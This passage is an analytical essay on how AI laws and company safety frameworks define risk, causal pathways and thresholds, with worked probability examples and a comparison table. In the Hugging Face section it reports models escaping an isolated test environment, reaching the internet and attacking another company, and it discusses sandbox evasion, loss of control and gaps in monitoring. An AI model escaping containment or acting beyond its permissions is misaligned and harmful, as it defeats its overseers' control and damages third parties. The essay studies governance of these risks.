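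Researchers can at least watch for the gradual harm that the accumulative hypothesis describes. If AI were weakening society in this way, they should find that damage from cyberattacks takes longer to repair, that trust in elections is falling where AI propaganda is common, or that one kind of harm increasingly sets off another. If they found the opposite for many years, the hypothesis would become less likely. A sudden takeover might give no such warning. The two risks also call for different remedies. A company can reduce the chance of a takeover by keeping one dangerous model under control, but that would do little about thousands of ordinary systems that each do a little damage. Stronger hospitals, power grids and public institutions would help more. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend many of the same measures without believing that humanity is at risk.

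## What AI laws and company frameworks require

Lawmakers and AI companies had to define risk while these arguments continued. The EU's AI Act, the main European law on artificial intelligence, defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*. This definition closely follows Guide 51, so it includes neither a cause nor a pathway. *Risk levels*, a page explaining the Act by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, also lists only probability and severity.

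The Act's second definition, in Article 3(65), covers the "systemic risk" of the most capable general-purpose models. The risk must come specifically from those models' high-impact capabilities and be able to spread widely through the businesses that build on them. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because so many people use the models or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Examples in *Recital 110*, part of the Act's preamble, include major accidents and negative effects on democratic processes.

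The word "actual" covers harm that people have already observed, even if nobody can explain it, as at the Welsh nickel refinery. "Reasonably foreseeable" is less clear, because a person can foresee a harm without foreseeing the steps that lead to it. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered this problem in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Workers in Edinburgh had left a manhole open under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy climbed in, and a lamp fell and set off an explosion that burned him badly. The court held the employer liable because a child could be expected to burn himself on a lamp, even though nobody could have expected the explosion. This British negligence case doesn't bind European courts, but it shows how a harm can be foreseeable in law when its exact pathway is not.

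The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in 2025, requires more. Signing it is voluntary, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. A company that signs agrees to the following procedure.

1. It identifies the systemic risks of its model. Four are always on the list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the model.
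2. It writes scenarios for each risk.
3. It models the risk, which means working out the pathways by which the harm could come about.
4. It estimates the probability and severity of the harm, in numbers or in words.
5. It decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The Code therefore requires companies to describe a pathway, give evidence from tests and other research, and estimate the risk, though not necessarily as a number. But companies must assess the risks on the Code's list even if they have not identified a pathway. A company that cannot think of any way it could lose control of its model, for example, must still assess loss of control and can only argue that the risk is low.

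### American rules and the International AI Safety Report

The AI Risk Management Framework (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary guidance. It treats risk as a measure of how probable an event is and how large its consequences would be, and follows ISO 31000 in counting good consequences as well as bad ones. It asks organisations to document the likelihood and size of each impact they identify, using sources such as past uses and incident reports, but it doesn't ask them to document the causal steps that lead to the impact. NIST also warns that being unable to measure a risk properly doesn't show that the risk is high or low, which is relevant to both Xing's and Hubinger's arguments.

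The International AI Safety Report 2026, a research review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, places no duties on anyone. It can therefore include a risk with weak evidence and explain how weak that evidence is. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may adopt useless rules if they act before they have enough evidence, but may leave people unprotected if they wait.

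California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, does create duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to explain how it meets such laws, restates the test. The law covers foreseeable and material risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The statute also counts serious injuries towards the 50, which OpenAI's summary omits. It limits the incidents to a few kinds:

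- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- the model carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

These are outlines of pathways that the legislature itself wrote. Larsen's virus fits the first outline fairly well if the AI supplies the expertise. Soares's unimaginable method could fit only the last, and a lawyer would have to argue that a method nobody can imagine is still foreseeable. *Hughes* suggests that this argument is more plausible than it sounds. Hubinger's 10% figure isn't tied to a specific incident, so it fits none of the outlines.

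The law requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they manage these risks. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

| Text | Must anyone describe a pathway? | Must there be evidence? | Must there be a number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, "risk" | No | Not in the definition | Probability is part of it, but a figure is optional |
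| AI Act, "systemic risk" | No | Harm must be actual or reasonably foreseeable | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, once a risk is on the list | Yes | An estimate, in figures or words |
| NIST framework | No | Yes, where it is available | An estimate, in figures or words |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | No duties | No duties | No duties |
| SB 53 | The law supplies the outlines | Risk must be foreseeable and material | Only for the size of the harm |

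### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2 of its main safety policy, concerns "severe harm", which it defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. An AI-assisted attack that killed 500 people would be a catastrophe under Californian law but would fall below OpenAI's threshold.

OpenAI gives most attention to what it calls Tracked Categories. In April 2025 these were biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A capability qualifies if the risk it creates meets five criteria.

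1. Plausible: somebody can identify a causal pathway to severe harm that advanced AI makes possible.
2. Measurable: OpenAI has, or can build, tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: a plausible threat model (an account of who or what would cause the harm, and how) ends in harm on the required scale.
4. Net new: people could not have brought about the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021.
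5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm immediately, or nobody would have a feasible way to prevent it from following.

Of the four demands that a call for a pathway can involve, the first criterion includes only one, a description of the pathway. The second also requires evidence, but only about what the model can do, not about the rest of the pathway. A test showing that a model can explain a laboratory procedure would satisfy it, even if beginners who read the explanation still could not carry out the procedure. None of the five criteria requires a probability.

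OpenAI doesn't apply the first criterion very strictly either. It tracks self-improvement because AI that speeds up AI research could produce new capabilities faster than people can oversee them, with severe consequences that the company calls hard to predict. This pathway has definite early steps but a vague last step, as Soares's does. The main difference is that OpenAI had a way to measure how far a model had moved along the pathway, for instance by asking whether the model was as useful to its researchers as a mid-career engineer.

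OpenAI first decides whether a capability presents "a real risk of severe harm", then uses five criteria to decide whether to track it. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* incorrectly reported that a capability counts as relevant to risk only if it meets all five. Capabilities that fail a criterion can become Research Categories, which OpenAI says could still cause or contribute to severe harm. A missing causal pathway therefore lowers a danger's priority, but the danger may still be a risk.

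OpenAI made both nuclear and radiological risks Research Categories in 2025, although it expected nuclear risks to be the more severe of the two. It said that nobody outside government can fully study weapons development because so much of the information is classified. How a nuclear bomb kills people is well known, so the difficulty was in measuring the capability, not in finding a pathway to mass death.

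When a model crosses the "High" threshold in a Tracked Category, OpenAI has to put safeguards in place before release, and at the "Critical" threshold it has to do so during development. For a Research Category, which has lower priority, it promises mainly to develop the threat model, work on tests and publish summaries. The LessWrong critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that cybersecurity is the only main category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

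### Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

OpenAI took some of its criteria from Meta. Meta's 2025 framework also required an identifiable causal pathway to a catastrophic outcome, and added that testers must be able to simulate at least one threat scenario along it. This is somewhat stricter than OpenAI's version, because even a clear pathway would not qualify if testers could not simulate any scenario along it.

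Google DeepMind sets its thresholds by identifying the main foreseeable pathways through which a model could cause severe harm, then working out the minimum capabilities a model would need for each. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 around regular risk reports, in which it explains how its models' capabilities, the threat models and the safeguards fit together. All three companies ask for a description and some evidence, but none promises a probability for every step of a pathway.

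### When doubt counts in favour of caution

Once a capability is on the list, companies ask whether a particular model has enough of it, rather than whether the capability could cause severe harm. OpenAI reports in its Frontier Governance Framework that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It gives this as an example of past caution, not quite as a promise to do the same every time. Anthropic had acted similarly in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

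OpenAI adds that some tests can help show that a model is below a threshold, but that a high score doesn't prove the model is above it. Bayes' theorem shows how this can happen. Suppose there is a 10% chance, before testing, that a model has crossed the threshold. Suppose also that 95% of models that have crossed it get a high score, but so do 30% of those that haven't, perhaps because the test is easier than a real attack.

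P(crossed | high score) = 0.1 × 0.95 / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 26%

P(crossed | low score) = 0.1 × 0.05 / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.7) ≈ 0.8%

After a low score, the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is only 0.8%. After a high score it is 26%, so the model has still probably not crossed. Whether the company should add safeguards anyway depends on the costs. If the safeguards cost $10 million, and going without them would cost $500 million on average if the model had crossed, they are worth buying whenever the chance is above 10/500, or 2%. The company should therefore clearly buy them after a high score, but can go without them after a low one. OpenAI has not published any such cutoff, so "cannot rule out" could mean a 1% chance or a 30% one. Read literally, it would cover almost any chance, since no test brings the probability to zero.

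OpenAI applied this reasoning to Astra, a model it was preparing for release. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in cybersecurity. It began to monitor all use of Astra with tools, and much of the work on the model stopped until it could meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold. The caution was justified in this case, but one case is little evidence of how often such doubts turn out to be right.

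So the burden of proof shifts once OpenAI tracks a danger. Anyone who wants OpenAI to track a new danger has to identify a pathway to harm, and until someone does, doubt is a reason not to track it. After that, OpenAI cites doubt about a model as a reason for caution. This can have odd results. Nobody can rule out that an AI will find a lethal method humans have not imagined, but that possibility triggers no precautions because there is no threshold for a model to cross.

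OpenAI has since proposed a rule that would apply more widely. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any large reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's stated aspiration was for this documentation to be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those engineers write in aviation and nuclear power. Later that year, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI's leaders proposed that all developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds.

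Under such a rule, the developer would have to argue that the whole run was acceptable, so a critic would no longer need to identify a causal pathway for a concern to be considered. But the people who write a safety case can only address dangers they have thought of, so they face the same problem as an analyst with a row called "other".

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, in an isolated environment. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the models escaped, connected to the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

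The incident is a useful test of the 2025 criteria because OpenAI had treated the relevant ability as a lower priority. Long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, was only a Research Category. But OpenAI had already described most of the pathway in the 2025 text, fifteen months before the incident. Under cybersecurity, it described models that could get around its sandboxes and monitoring, and warned that in combination with long-range autonomy this could undermine its control of every other risk. The text therefore doesn't support the conclusion that the demand for a pathway had hidden the danger.

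OpenAI gave other reasons for making long-range autonomy a Research Category rather than a Tracked Category. It thought the threat models were not mature enough, and explained that Research Categories in general either need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously or are dangerous mainly because they weaken safeguards. Measurability may have mattered as much as the demand for a pathway. OpenAI still planned to require a report on safeguards against misalignment for any autonomous model that reached High in a Tracked Category.

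The failure was closer to an error of estimation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said nobody was monitoring the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI confirmed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and had not covered every run in which models used tools. It has since made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on its most capable models, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

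Describing a pathway thus gives little protection if the people who described it think a step is unlikely and leave it unguarded. They also lost a chance to correct their low estimate, because without monitoring they would get less warning that the model was more capable than they thought. Doubt had not counted in favour of caution for this model in July, as it did for Astra in August.

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office said the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. These are allegations, and an OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that the suit appeared to single out one company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified.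 Still, the 2025 framework could help the state, because it is hard to call something unforeseeable after publishing a warning about it. OpenAI could answer that it had foreseen losing control of its own systems, not an attack on another company, but *Hughes* suggests that a court might not find that difference important.

The suit relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law, neither of which has a threshold of 50 deaths, which matters because the attack is not known to have killed anyone. The attack was strong evidence about an early part of a pathway to catastrophe, but the catastrophe did not follow.

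### The promised rewrite

On 18 August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. In its own announcement, OpenAI more cautiously promised to "evolve" the framework. It also wrote that it needed an approach that built on the framework and went beyond it.

OpenAI seems not to have published a new version of its framework by late November. It was still using the old ratings on 5 November, when it released a Critical-rated model for finding security flaws to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases, training without live internet access, and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public.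 These measures change how OpenAI handles models but don't settle which dangers it will track. The five criteria from April 2025, including the causal pathway, therefore still appear to be in force.

### Harms that build up slowly

SB 53 and OpenAI's criteria both fit sudden disasters better than gradual ones. Suppose a chatbot has 800 million users, and its bad medical advice kills one in ten million of them each year, or 80 people.

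800,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 80 deaths a year

A chatbot that kills 80 people a year, one at a time, has the same expected loss as a single yearly incident that kills 80. Only the single incident would pass California's threshold of 50 deaths, because the chatbot's victims would die in separate incidents. The chatbot would not create a catastrophic risk as the law defines it, even if it killed 800 people over ten years.

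Lawmakers had some reason to write the law this way, because it is much easier to tell whether a model contributed to one explosion than to 80 deaths in 80 hospitals. Consumer protection and product liability law can also deal with some of those deaths. The restriction is harder to defend for damage to a whole society, such as the accumulating disruptions Kasirzadeh describes, because there may be no individual victim who can sue.

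OpenAI's fifth criterion is slightly wider, since a slow harm can qualify if nobody could remedy it. But slow harms usually look remediable at every stage. A 1% fall in public trust is neither sudden nor irreparable, and by the time the total damage is irreparable, it may be too late to prevent it. Whoever applies the criterion therefore has to judge the whole sequence in advance.

Persuasion shows how the wording of a framework's criteria can affect which risks it covers. In 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework because its risks did not fit the criteria, and said that many of them needed society-wide solutions. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists other measures, such as investigating misuse and limiting the use of its tools for political campaigning. A year later OpenAI included harmful manipulation in the Frontier Governance Framework, as one of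 the four risks on the EU Code's list.

Listing manipulation as a risk has not yet led to much measurement of it. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but its work on manipulation is still at an early stage, and it has not set capability levels for manipulation that would require stronger safeguards. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release will often work better than testing before it. That is reasonable for influence campaigns, which depend on what many users do over time, but the harm may have begun by the time anyone finds it.

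European law covers slow harm most easily, because effects on democratic processes or on society as a whole do not have to come from one incident. The European Parliament wanted to go further, and a draft reproduced by Digital Policy Alert defined "significant risk" partly by how long the effects last. Legislators left that definition out of the final Act, but the severity of a harm can still include its duration.

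### How companies score on risk modelling

In a December 2025 SaferAI project, Stelling and colleagues rated the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would score 54%.

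Risk modelling counts towards the score for identifying risks, along with the classification of known risks and the search for unknown ones.

| Part of the assessment | Median | Best practice of all companies combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks, including risk modelling | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

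Identifying risks has the lowest median score of the four, but that score combines modelling with two other tasks, so it doesn't show how weak the modelling is. Most companies scored close to zero on committing to look for unknown risks. They tend to list familiar categories, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and have no process for finding what the list omits. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, did include such a process, according to a summary in a database of AI policies. All twelve companies also scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Such a company can estimate every step of a causal pathway and still have no rule for deciding whether the resulting risk is too high.

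The ratings partly reflect what SaferAI thinks good risk management is. Touzet and colleagues' case for risk modelling also came largely from SaferAI, so a company that doubts the value of modelling would lose marks for disagreeing. Stelling and colleagues warn that scoring involves judgement, that they rated whether a commitment was present and not how good it was, and that companies may do more or less than they write down. Some of the documents, including Anthropic's, have since changed. A reader could not have learned from OpenAI's 2025 framework that some of the company's test runs had no monitoring.
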